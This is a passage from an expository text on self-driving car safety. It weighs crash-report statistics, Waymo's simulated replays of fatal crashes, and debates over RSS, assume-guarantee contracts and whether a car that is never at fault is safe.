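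Georgescu and colleagues tested the method on five specifications from earlier research, each with a recorded violation. They compared its repairs with those of a simpler method that only deletes rules, and preferred repairs that kept more of the original guarantees. They report that their method consistently did better and found repairs that kept every original guarantee in all five cases. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the new assumptions would hold in use.

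The method can sometimes save a guarantee by choosing a convenient assumption. Suppose the recorded leader reversed when the gap was 5. The revised specification could assume that leaders reverse only when the gap is more than 3. This fits the recording and lets the car keep its original promise, but there is no reason to think drivers behave that way. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions to make a specification realizable instead of to describe the real environment. The designers would need to check the new assumption against observations of many drivers before putting a repaired controller on the road.

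## What do crash records show about collisions that other drivers start?

Driverless cars have travelled hundreds of millions of miles among drivers they can't control, and their crash records show how often those drivers hit them. The records are easy to misread because hitting another vehicle, starting a conflict and failing to avoid a collision are different things.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, call the road user who makes the first unexpected move the initiator, and the one who has to react the responder. All of them worked for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. If a driver turns left across oncoming traffic and an oncoming car hits the side of the turning car, the driver who turned is still the initiator. Scanlon and colleagues stress that these labels don't assign fault or right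 of way. The labels also don't show whether the crash was avoidable, because the oncoming driver may have had plenty of time to brake.

### Who hits whom

Since 2021, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't leave a crash out because a safety driver took over at the last moment. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any physical contact, however slight.

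*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents the regulator's analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. All but 56 involved cars or other light vehicles. The table shows the four most common crash types among them.

| Type of crash | Share of light-vehicle crashes | Who hit whom |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31 per cent | Another vehicle hit the automated one in 97 per cent |
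| Angle or sideswipe, same direction | 21 per cent | Another vehicle hit the automated one in 94 per cent |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 20 per cent | Something backed into the automated vehicle in 67 per cent; it backed into another vehicle in 3 per cent |
| Forward impact involving no other driver | 10 per cent | The automated vehicle mostly hit stationary objects |

In about 60 per cent of the crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was stationary. When another vehicle rear-ended a driverless one, the driverless one had stopped in 78 per cent of cases, was moving at a lower steady speed in 13 per cent and was slowing down in 9 per cent. The typical crash therefore resembles the boxed-in car's, in which another driver fails to stop and hits a stationary car. But the analysis doesn't record whether the stationary car had room to escape, or whether it had stopped somewhere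 sensible.

Most of these crashes were minor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, separated out the more serious ones. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Their paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

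| | All 736 crashes | The 159 more serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The automated vehicle was stationary | 58 per cent | 38 per cent |
| The automated vehicle hit the other party | 9 per cent | 14 per cent |
| It was, or may have been, the main contributor | 10 per cent | 14 per cent |

The description of the automated vehicle as stationary and blameless fits minor collisions better than serious crashes. In most of the serious crashes, the automated vehicle was moving, so its controller still had options for responding. In both groups, though, the other road user usually hit the automated vehicle.

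A car can also contribute to a crash in which another vehicle hits it, so being hit from behind doesn't prove that the other driver started the crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was or may have been the main contributor in 7 of the 53 more serious front-to-rear crashes, but it was the striking vehicle in only 3. It may therefore have been mainly responsible for at least 4 crashes in which it was struck, though these numbers are small.

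The companies write the crash descriptions, which could bias any study that relies on them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, Jang (2026) used a language model to extract details from the descriptions in the same federal reports, then compared the results with the separate fields that record which parts of the vehicles touched. Those fields showed the automated vehicle as the striking one in 26 crashes. The model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them, even though it had been instructed to ignore fault and consider only the contact. Human readers work from the same descriptions, so the companies' framing could influence them too, though perhaps less than it did the model.

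### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Crash counts don't show whether driverless cars crash often, because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if it is getting safer. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, and Waymo is the only company in the IIHS study that publishes enough of it.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes that people would or might have reported to the police. That rate of 1.28 per million miles is 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time.

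The reduction depended on which vehicle struck the other. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, but this figure rests on only 13 crashes. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 65 per cent fewer to 3 per cent more, so there may have been no improvement.

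Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. It has an interest in the result, but it uses methods published in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. In an earlier peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

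| Crashes that injured somebody | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's number | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 per cent |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96 per cent |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 per cent |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82 per cent |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48 per cent |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected at the human rate, but almost half of Waymo's. In a front-to-rear crash between two vehicles, one hits the other, so human drivers should be in each position about equally often. If Waymo's cars never ran into anyone ahead, but other drivers hit them from behind as often as they hit human-driven cars, the expected 169 front-to-rear crashes would fall by half, to about 85. The actual number was 88, which suggests that in most of these crashes another driver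 hit Waymo's car from behind.

Waymo's table doesn't show which vehicle hit the other, so this is only a consistency check. The expected number also depends on Waymo's upward adjustment for injury crashes that human drivers don't report. Waymo's method makes no such adjustment for airbag-deployment crashes, and front-to-rear crashes of that type fell by a similar proportion, from 57 to 34. Both results are consistent with a car that almost never hits others from behind but can do little to prevent other drivers from hitting it that way.

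The same reasoning gives a very different result at intersections. A crash there usually has one initiator and one responder, so human drivers should be responders in about half of the expected 404. A car that never started a conflict, but was no better than a human driver at avoiding crashes that others started, would still have had about 200 of these crashes. Waymo's cars had 15, which is over 90 per cent fewer even if other drivers started them all. Part of the difference may come from where and when the cars drive, but it is too large to fit the view that a crash is unavoidable whenever another driver starts it.

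Neither comparison uses the competent and careful driver that regulators have in mind as its benchmark. Teoh and colleagues point out that their human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Driving conditions also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. The human mileage also covers whole urban areas, while Waymo serves only parts of them.

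Injuries are also less likely when the car is empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo vehicle had nobody inside. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a fairly serious crash injures somebody. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to everybody involved, including people outside its car. It adds that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by a similar amount.

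There is much less evidence on deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo had none during the study, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of the same result. Waymo says even its current mileage is too low to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

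### Hitting, being hit and standing still

Other companies don't publish enough mileage for such comparisons, but a method called quasi-induced exposure can partly make up for this. It compares how often a group of vehicles rear-ends others with how often other drivers rear-end them. The second number roughly measures how much the group drives, assuming that careless drivers hit vehicles in proportion to the time those vehicles spend on the road.

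Jang applied this to the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles from all companies and found about 12 in which the automated vehicle hit the one ahead for every 100 in which another vehicle hit it (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the ratio is 100 to 100. Without the company that contributed most of the crashes, the estimate is 14, but the interval widens to between 0 and 45, so it is much less certain that the result holds for the other companies.

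If automated cars brake abruptly, more drivers will run into them, and this method's ratio will look better even though the cars hit others no less often. Jang considers this possibility and finds no sign of it, because automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact slightly less often than human-driven ones. That is weak evidence, since a car that is stationary at impact may have braked hard two seconds earlier. The IIHS figures are a better check, at least for Waymo. Its rate of being hit from behind was probably no higher than that of human drivers, so harsh braking can't explain most of the difference.

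Jang's data also show how often a car had stopped before the collision, which is what passive safety requires.

| Type of crash | Automated vehicle stationary at impact | Human-driven vehicle stationary at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65 per cent | 6 per cent |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 42 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Straight paths that cross | 20 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
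| Rear-end | 52 per cent | 65 per cent |

In every type of crash except rear-end crashes, automated vehicles had stopped far more often than human-driven vehicles in the same position. But many were still moving, including four out of five in crashes where straight paths crossed. The fleets therefore don't achieve passive safety against everything other drivers do, which is unsurprising because it would require enormous gaps in traffic.

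### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

In 2021, when driverless cars had covered far fewer miles, Waymo used simulation to estimate how its software would have handled fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues identified 107 that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They used 72 and excluded the rest, mainly because there was too little evidence to reconstruct the crash, the road no longer matched Waymo's map or the speed limit was above 45 miles an hour.

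They built each simulation in four steps:

1. An outside engineering firm worked out how the road users had moved before the crash, using police reports, photographs and vehicle data recorders where these were available. The firm didn't know what the reconstructions were for.
2. Waymo replaced one of the first two vehicles involved with its own software. If both were suitable passenger vehicles, it ran a separate simulation for each.
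3. The researchers adjusted the timing so that the two road users would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, a small difference in speed could have removed the conflict. For example, if the original driver had been speeding and the software kept to the limit, the software might have arrived after the other car had gone.
4. The software started too far away to detect the other road user and then drove as it normally would. The other road user followed the reconstructed path without reacting.

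A crash caused by running a red light needed a different third step, because the software would never have entered the junction. The researchers gave the software an artificial green light to work out the timing, then restored the red light for the test.

Scanlon and colleagues give the results for responders as percentages, which correspond to the numbers below.

| Role the software took over | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
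|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82 per cent) | 4 (10 per cent) | 3 (8 per cent) |

The perfect score for initiators is not very surprising, because every crash began with a human driver's unexpected action, such as running a red light or drifting out of a lane, and the software is designed not to do such things. The result doesn't show that the software would never start a conflict, for example by stopping where nobody expects it to. Scanlon and colleagues say that a widely deployed automated system might have a different set of crashes.

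The responder results are more informative because the software had to deal with another driver's mistake. It avoided about four in five of these crashes, even though the other driver never reacted. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind at about the same speed as in the original crash. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the software avoided or reduced the severity of every other crash, including all 20 simulations with a pedestrian or cyclist.

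The company tested its own product in its own simulator and decided for itself who had started each crash. Hiring an outside firm for the reconstructions reduced one source of bias, but not these. Each crash also had only one reconstruction, although police reports leave speeds and positions uncertain. Three unchanged crashes out of 39 are too few to establish a general rate. But the road data collected since then show a similar pattern, with large reductions at intersections and the smallest reduction in front-to-rear crashes.

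In a later study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, Waymo compared its software with a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict as it develops. This is a stricter standard than the drivers in the original crashes, some of whom may have been drunk or distracted. Waymo used the responder crashes it considered "potentially avoidable" from the same Chandler set, which excluded every crash in which another vehicle hit the responder's car from behind.

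That exclusion is convenient when comparing braking with steering, since hard braking won't help a car that is about to be hit from behind. But it treats the crashes as unavoidable without testing whether they were. A stopped car with a clear road ahead can sometimes escape by pulling away early enough. Whether the cars in Chandler could have done this depends on the space around them and how early their sensors could detect the danger.

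Waymo also adopted the attentive driver as a benchmark for approving its software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes simulated tests in which the software is always the responder and must meet a standard based on that driver's performance. Waymo can't make the same comparison with real crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive.

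### Could the automated car have avoided it?

Crashes that other drivers start range from unavoidable to easily avoidable. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes several such collisions in simulation. In one, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the Waymo car braked fully but could only slow from 44 to 31 miles an hour before the impact, which roughly halved its kinetic energy. In two others, something hid a vehicle that was about to cross the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car slowed by 23 miles an hour and began to swerve in one, but had too little time to slow significantly in the other.

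A crash that leaves no time to brake may still have been avoidable earlier. If the car had approached the blocked view more slowly, it would have had more time to react once the other vehicle appeared.

A car's response can also matter after the first impact. Teoh and colleagues recount a case in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that stopped its driverless service in October 2023. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. It may have had little chance of avoiding the first contact, but the dragging resulted from its own driving. A contract of the form A ⇒ G that assumed nobody would throw a pedestrian in front of the car would have permitted the dragging. NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise because the company hadn't fully reported the crash. A database that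 relies on companies' own reports can contain omissions of this kind.

A simulation of one company's software can show that a reconstructed crash was avoidable, but not that it was unavoidable, because a different controller might have avoided it. Most of the other sources don't address avoidability.

| Source | Who produced it | Does it identify who started the crash? | Does it test whether the car could have avoided it? |
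|---|---|---|---|
| Wiacek | The US regulator, from companies' reports | No, mainly who hit whom | No |
| Teoh and colleagues | The insurers' research institute, from the same reports | Partly, by judging the main contributor | No |
| Jang | A single author, from the same reports | No, only who hit whom | No |
| Waymo's crash figures | Waymo | No, they count crashes regardless of fault | No |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Waymo, in simulation | Yes | Only for Waymo's 2021 software |

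None of the crash studies classifies collisions by intent. They would count a driver who rammed a Waymo from behind on purpose the same way as one who hit it while reading a phone. The figures therefore can't show how much of the danger from other drivers is malicious.

These sources also don't show how often drivers exceed the limits that a specification assumes. The reports record whether a vehicle was slowing down before a crash, for instance, but not whether the leader braked at 7 metres per second squared or 9. Adding such measurements still wouldn't give the rate, because most violations don't end in a crash. If a leader brakes at 9 when the car behind has assumed a maximum of 8, the car behind will often have enough extra gap to avoid a collision. To find out how often the assumption fails, researchers would have to record braking, acceleration and sideways movement in ordinary traffic.

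## Is a car that is never at fault a safe car?

A self-driving car that another driver hits at a red light has been in a collision but hasn't caused one. No controller can rule out that collision, so some designers promise only that their car will never cause one. Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) described RSS as a way to stop automated cars from causing collisions, even if it might not prevent every collision.

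In the formula for the guarantee, "no collision" becomes "no collision that this car causes". The new guarantee is weaker because it covers fewer collisions, and a controller may be able to meet it whatever other drivers do. But people often disagree about which car caused a collision, even though it is easy to tell that one happened.

### Safety among many drivers

David Manheim defends the change in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), using driving as his example to answer critics who doubted that formal proofs could be useful for physical systems operating among people. He observes that people call somebody a safe driver for driving defensively, even though another car could still crash into them. He takes safety in settings where many people act at once to mean that an agent's own behaviour doesn't cause harm, not that no harm occurs.

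Manheim's plan starts with an operating-system kernel proven free of certain faults. Software running on it would keep the car within the RSS rules, and engineers would estimate how often the sensors fail. Together, these would put a limit on the risk that the car causes a crash.

Manheim argues that if a system counted as safe only when no damage could occur in any situation involving it, the only safe AI would be a "universal dictator" with the power to control every outcome. For a car, that would mean controlling every other driver. He makes a similar point about software. Engineers can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, but the proof won't stop somebody from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

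A self-driving car can't control other drivers. This is a good argument against demanding absolute safety, but it doesn't show that causing no collisions is enough. The car can still brake for a driver who runs a red light. Designers can therefore choose a standard between the two, such as requiring the car to avoid every collision it has room to avoid.

### What counts as causing a crash?

Manheim first wrote that if other drivers follow the law, cars using RSS will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong. A commenter he calls Oliver objected that the proof covers an extremely simplified world. Real pedestrians don't follow RSS, and a real road could be more slippery than the car estimated, the software could misread the layout, or an obstruction could force cars off the road for a few metres.

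Oliver wrongly said that RSS doesn't mention pedestrians. He later acknowledged that the paper covers them, but called its treatment "extremely cursory". Manheim changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes.

These corrections cover the pedestrian who jumps out, but not the slippery road. In the earlier RSS example, both cars travel at 30 metres a second, and the rear car keeps a gap of 83 metres, calculated on the assumption that it can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the road under its tyres allows only 3, and the leader brakes at the permitted 8, the rear car can hit the stationary leader at about 16 metres a second. The rear car measured every position and speed correctly and the leader broke no rule, so the rear car caused the crash. Manheim replies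 that engineers already handle such problems by estimating failure rates. That is reasonable, but it makes the car's own braking another assumption of the guarantee.

Oliver also called "causing" a confusing word, and another commenter gave examples. If a saboteur pours oil on the road and a car slides and crashes, the saboteur is at fault. If the oil came from a truck that tipped over, it is less clear whether the truck's driver is at fault. If the road is icy, perhaps the city caused the crash by not salting it. Asking whether the car could have avoided the crash doesn't settle who is at fault. Manheim wouldn't blame a driver for failing to stop where somebody had removed the stop sign, but a careful driver might have recognised the junction as dangerous anyway.

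Nearly every crash between two cars has at least two causes in the ordinary sense, since it wouldn't have happened if either car had been elsewhere. To single one out, people need a rule about how each driver should have behaved. So a promise that a car never causes a collision means, in practice, that it never breaks some stated rule in a way that leads to one, and how much safety that promise provides depends on the rule.

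### Shrinking the assumptions

In the same thread, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected more broadly that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where the car may meet things its designers never considered. To act cautiously, the car has to recognise when something is unfamiliar. It can do this only if its internal representation of the scene separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that. Movement is also difficult to predict. The car has to allow for toddlers, deer and kangaroos, and companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport whose riders move in highly variable ways.

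Manheim agreed with the general claim but said it didn't affect his narrower aim of designing cars that don't cause accidents. It seems to affect that aim too. If a car hits somebody on a new kind of scooter because it mispredicted how the scooter would move, most people would say the car caused the crash. The guarantee holds only if we also assume that the car perceives and predicts correctly.

Dietterich proposed calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from". Researchers would state all their assumptions and measure progress by how far they could shrink them. Manheim liked the idea and added "modulo assumptions" to his title.

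Contract refinement, which favours the contract that assumes less, is one way to measure progress. By that test, a contract that allows for the car ahead braking at up to 8 metres per second squared is better than one that allows for up to 6, but it also makes the car keep a longer gap. A car that never drove would score best by this test alone, so a measure of progress also has to include how well the car can drive.

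Assumptions can also become false after a car goes on sale. Dietterich recommends Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as something an organisation has to maintain by continually looking for anomalies and near misses and updating the design in response. He adds that the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and turnover among the people who do this work.

### Blame as a broken contract

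A contract can specify the rule that the word "cause" leaves undefined. In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) give each car a ranking of properties such as safety, lawfulness and comfort. The car predicts which properties each possible action would satisfy, then compares the actions from the highest rank down. It prefers the action that satisfies more properties at the first rank where they differ.

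In one example, a car can choose between two safe actions. One avoids a deadlock and saves fuel, and the other is comfortable and courteous. Since both are safe, the car compares them on the next priority, avoiding a deadlock, which ranks above fuel, comfort and courtesy. It therefore chooses the first action.

An assume-guarantee profile combines such a ranking with assumptions about other road users. The car assumes that they put safety first, but not that they always obey the law. In return, it guarantees to follow its own ranking. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest three basic guarantees for every car:

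- It takes no action that makes a collision inevitable.
- It obeys traffic law unless doing so would lead to an inevitable collision.
- It may break the law to get out of a deadlock if it can do so safely.

An agent is to blame if it violates its guarantee and the violation makes another agent's assumption false and leads to an unwanted situation. This definition avoids an endless search for earlier causes, because an investigator only has to compare what each agent did with what it guaranteed. It works less well for human drivers, who haven't guaranteed anything. Somebody would have to assign them a profile, and they might not accept it.

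### Two cars and a yellow light

Phan-Minh and colleagues describe two cars, X and Y, approaching a junction where the light is yellow. X wrongly believes that the light is about to turn red, and assumes that Y believes this too. Y correctly believes that the light will stay yellow long enough for both cars to cross, and assumes that X knows this.

| What the cars do | Result if the light is about to turn red | Result if it stays yellow long enough |
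|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | Safe and lawful, but no progress | Safe and lawful, but no progress |
| Both keep moving | Safe, but unlawful | Safe and lawful, with progress |
| X slows and Y keeps moving | Collision | Collision |

X expects both cars to slow down, while Y expects both to keep moving. So X slows, Y keeps moving, and they collide. In the model, they don't collide if X keeps moving and Y slows, so Y is presumably behind X.

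Phan-Minh and colleagues attribute the collision to errors in perception and don't say which car is to blame. Under their definition, blame depends on whether the cars are judged by their own beliefs or by the facts. Each car chose its top-ranked action given what it believed, so neither violated its guarantee and neither is to blame by that standard. Judged by the facts, X is to blame because it slowed when it should have kept moving. If Y was following X, RSS would probably make Y responsible instead, because a following car must leave enough room for the one in front to brake.

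Judging a car's actions by its beliefs about its surroundings would excuse the manufacturer for crashes that better sensors would have prevented, while judging them by the facts would blame the car even for mistakes that no available sensor could have prevented. A contract therefore has to specify how accurate the car's beliefs must be, as well as how the car should act on them.

Responsibility can also depend on what each car was able to do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers two cars approaching a junction in snow. Both follow the same strategy, which includes some chance of not braking, but only one could have been certain of stopping. If they collide, the paper suggests that this car should bear more of the responsibility. It divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory based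 on how much each participant contributes to the outcome. This seems fair after a crash, but a manufacturer that fitted better brakes could get more of the blame.

### If every car follows the same contract

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) proves that if every car follows a common set of rules, none will collide and, in light traffic, all will reach their destinations. The cars move in steps on a grid of streets with traffic lights at every junction. In each step, cars in front choose before those behind. Each car uses a ranking of ten rules to pick its preferred action. If a lane change conflicts with another car's plans, the cars compare how long each has gone without progress, and the one that has waited longest has priority.

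Every car also has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible in a straight line until it stops. It may do this at any time and is never at fault for a collision that results. The safety proof uses the backup plans as follows:

1. At the start, every car can carry out its backup plan without a collision.
2. In each step, a car may take only an action that causes no collision and leaves every car, including itself, with a safe backup plan. It always has at least one such action, because it can brake.
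3. Every car therefore has a safe backup plan at the next step, and the argument repeats.

This proof is by induction, like those for RSS and for the centrally coordinated vehicles of Bozga and Sifakis. It also requires accurate sensing and communication, no obstacles on the road, and at most two lanes in each direction. The model has no pedestrians or cyclists.

The safety proof would still hold if all the cars stopped forever, so Cai and colleagues separately prove that the cars make progress, which they note RSS doesn't do. A car that keeps losing priority eventually becomes the one that has waited longest, and then it gets priority. On each stretch of road, the car at the front can eventually move on, which makes room for each car behind it in turn.

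This argument fails if cars fill a loop of streets and each waits for the one ahead. The proof therefore requires fewer than M − 1 cars in the network, where M is the number of grid squares in the smallest loop, not counting junctions. If that loop has 20 squares, the network can contain at most 18 cars, however large it is.

Cai and colleagues ran 100 simulations on each of three maps, with more cars than this limit allows. No cars collided or deadlocked, and on average 36 to 77 per cent of them, depending on the map, reached their destinations within 250 steps. The lack of collisions mainly confirms that the program matches the proof, because every simulated car followed the rules. The lack of deadlocks is more informative, because the proof doesn't cover such heavy traffic.

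### One driver outside the contract

The safety proof requires every car to leave the others able to carry out their backup plans, so its guarantee can fail if even one driver doesn't. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 3 squares a step, the top speed in the simulations, and can slow by 1 in each step. It needs 2 + 1 = 3 squares to stop. A human driver swerves into its lane 2 squares ahead, at speed 1. In the next step the human stops, while the self-driving car brakes to speed 2, moves 2 squares and hits the human's car. The self-driving car was carrying out its backup plan, so under the contract it isn't at fault.

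The crash can also involve cars that the intruder never touched. Suppose another car was travelling directly behind the car in front at the same speed, which was safe under the contract because both cars needed 3 squares to stop. The crash stopped the car in front after only 2 squares. The car behind, which has also kept to the contract throughout, brakes as hard as it can, but it moves 2 squares and then 1 more and runs into the wreck.

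A violation doesn't make a collision certain. If the intruder had kept moving at speed 1, the first car could have stopped in time. But the proof no longer guarantees a safe stop, because the outcome depends on what the intruder does next. In a 2021 poster about their project, Cai and colleagues list as one challenge that other agents can intentionally make safety impossible.

The right to brake at any time also becomes harder to defend in mixed traffic. Needless hard braking, like the stop in front of the lorry, can lead to a crash for which the car is still not at fault under the contract.

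### The liability objection

Manufacturers have an interest in a standard under which their cars are never to blame. Intel, which owned Mobileye when RSS appeared, said the formula could "bring certainty to the open questions of liability and blame". The Drive's *Intel Wants to Use Math to Prove Self Driving Cars Are Safe* said a mathematical proof that self-driving cars weren't to blame could be very appealing. According to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), some people saw a presentation by Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, as an attempt to avoid liability. A commenter on Manheim's post quoted a Mobileye document that proposed a "safety seal" to make cars safer and protect manufacturers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability".

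The conflict of interest is worst if manufacturers choose the assumptions. Suppose a manufacturer assumes that the car in front will brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared instead of 8. At 30 metres a second, its own cars can then follow at 64 metres instead of 83. If the car in front brakes at 8, the car behind can hit it at about 12 metres a second. Under RSS, the car in front is responsible because it exceeded the assumed limit, although the longer gap would have prevented the crash. Assuming that other drivers behave better than they do therefore makes the manufacturer's cars more dangerous but less often at fault. This is a strong reason for regulators to set the limits, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed.

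In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) wrote that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame", and called it a misunderstanding that RSS was designed to make manufacturers immune to liability. Under RSS, a self-driving car with a green light may not hit a vehicle that has run a red light and is blocking the junction, and would be at fault if it did. The self-driving car may break a traffic law to escape a collision, for example by crossing a solid line.

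RSS doesn't allow the car to escape one crash by causing another, even if the second seems less severe. Shashua argues that the car could misjudge the severity, for instance because it doesn't know there is a baby in the other vehicle. He adds that society could choose to allow such manoeuvres and hold whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it.

Shashua also challenged critics to find a crash for which RSS and common sense would assign blame differently. He said Mobileye had found none, even after checking 37 types of crash that covered 99.4 per cent of the 6 million in an American government study. This is useful evidence about how RSS assigns blame, but it doesn't show how many crashes the car would avoid. Suppose one fleet has ten collisions per million miles, all other drivers' fault, and another has two, both its own fault, with all the collisions equally severe.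 Passengers in the first fleet are in five times as many collisions per mile, even though their cars are never at fault.

A low crash rate isn't enough either, as Mobileye later argued. People also expect drivers not to take unreasonable risks, and a reckless driver can go a long time without crashing.

### Adding a duty to avoid collisions

Designers can answer the objection by requiring the car to avoid crashes that other drivers start, as the fifth rule of RSS does. Manheim notes that this rule is the most challenging of the five, and that the guarantee of not being at fault doesn't generally require it. A manufacturer could therefore leave the rule out and still advertise that guarantee. Leaving it out could make the car much less safe, since Waymo's software avoided about four in five of the simulated crashes that other drivers started.

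The duty needs careful wording. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a collision as preventable if at least one driving policy π, from a permitted set, would have avoided it. A duty to avoid every preventable collision would then be

∃f ∀e: (∃π: no collision in run(π, e)) ⇒ no collision in run(f, e).

The van straddling two lanes shows why this can be impossible. The collision is preventable whichever way the van goes, but no single strategy prevents it in both cases. The formula requires a dominant strategy for avoiding collisions, which often doesn't exist.

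A regulator can solve this by choosing one reference driver r in advance:

∃f ∀e: no collision in run(r, e) ⇒ no collision in run(f, e).

The 2026 paper uses a reference driver to test whether a collision was preventable. A collision that this driver would have avoided was preventable, but one it would not have avoided may also have been, because the driver only changes its speed and a swerve might have worked. The duty to avoid every collision the reference driver would avoid is always realizable if that driver reacts only to what it has already observed and the car can do everything the driver does, since the car could copy the driver.

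The reference driver must also comply with the car's other guarantees. If it sometimes avoids a crash by swerving in front of another vehicle, a controller may be unable to do the same without breaking the rule against reckless cut-ins. If it reacts only as fast as a human, the duty has the weakness of any human benchmark. A regulator could later choose a faster reference driver, though, without changing the rest of the contract. The duty applies no matter who started the conflict, so a car that failed to avoid a crash the reference driver would have avoided has broken its contract, even if the other driver was mainly to blame.
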